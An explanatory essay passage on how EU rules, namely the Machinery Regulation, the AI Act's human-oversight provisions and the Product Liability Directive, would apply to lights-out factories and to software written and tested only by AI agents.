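The Digital Omnibus also exempted machinery from the direct application of Article 14. Robots and driverless vehicles in factories will instead come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to avoid overlapping rules, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

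The consolidated text of the regulation (European Union, 2026) already includes several rules on autonomous machines. A machine that learns or changes its behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, much as Robbins wanted. Where relevant, it must also tell operators in an understandable way "what it is going to do and why". Designers should avoid giving operators monitoring work that needs long concentration, which Bainbridge warned people do badly.

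Driverless mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk. Where relevant, they must also have a remote supervision system and be unable to run when it is off. The system must warn the supervisor of danger and give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. The supervisor may use the system only to stop the machine, start it or move it to safety, and only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen.

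Other rules are relevant to accidents like those in the Australian mines. A machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns. When machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Most machines must have an emergency stop as a backup to their other protections.

The regulation requires safety software in machines with learning behaviour to be able to record data on its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records are only for authorities to check whether the machine complies, and the regulation doesn't require the owner's staff to study them.

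### A lights-out plant and an unread codebase

If a plant like the one in Shenyang were built in Europe after January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) would require its driverless carts to have a fence or a way to detect people, and its robots to have stop controls. The same rules would apply to any machines the owner made for its own use. Manufacturers would also have to assess the risks of machines working together.

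An AI camera that stops a robot when someone comes near would count as a safety component under the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. Software that chooses which part to make next probably wouldn't, because the Commission doesn't treat optimisation or automation as a safety function in itself. The software could still count if a malfunction might hurt someone.

The law would therefore do a lot to protect a repair worker who walked into the unlit plant, but much less to ensure that anyone knew why the schedule had changed or noticed hairline cracks in ten thousand brake parts. Other laws cover brake safety, but they don't require anyone to understand the factory either.

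The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems might not cover a codebase that nobody reads. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* classify an AI system by its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. The draft was open for comment until 23 July 2026, so the details could change. Under this approach, a coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because nobody reads the code it writes. If it writes a payroll program that contains only fixed rules for calculating pay, the Act probably wouldn't treat that program as an AI system at all.

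If AI agents wrote a program that used AI to rank job applicants, Article 14 of the EU AI Act could apply, because the Act lists employment as a high-risk area. Recruiters would have to be able to understand the program's limits and overrule its rankings, but nobody would have to read its code. The Machinery Regulation is stricter about software that protects people from machines. It requires the machine to identify that software and keep evidence of changes to it. An owner could then prove which version was running at the time of an accident, even if nobody had ever read it.

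### Who answers for software that no person has read

If StrongDM's access software let an intruder in because of a mistake in code that only agents had seen, the victims would want to know who was responsible. Stanford Law School names three candidates: the engineers who designed the software factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code and the company that sold the product. It does not choose among them, and it argues that no regulatory framework addresses software made this way.

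The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defect in the software causes certain kinds of harm to individuals, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, and whether or not anyone read the code. The manufacturer can't avoid this liability through a contract. But a business that lost money because an intruder copied its files would still depend mainly on its contract with the seller.

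That contract probably favours the seller. Software companies have long sold their products "as is", with strict limits on what customers can claim. Stanford Law School points out that the wording has barely changed, although it once covered mistakes that people missed and now also covers code that nobody checked. If a customer asked how the software was made, the company could honestly answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against imitations of real services, and the scores were high enough. The customer would have little basis for judging that answer, because no industry standard defines a good enough score.

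A confident seller could offer a warranty tied to test scores and the range of situations the tests cover. Stanford Law School found nobody doing this and suggested that insurers don't know how to price the risk and that investors would see it as extra liability. The seller would also need to state in the terms how much harm the remaining failures could do, because test scores don't measure that.

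A customer whose access system has just failed needs someone at the supplier who can explain it, and compensation wouldn't provide that. A cautious customer could ask for the right to send an expert to question the supplier's engineers about how the software decides whom to let in, and the engineers would have to answer without AI. Some suppliers would refuse, and others would have to pay a few engineers to keep reading the code.
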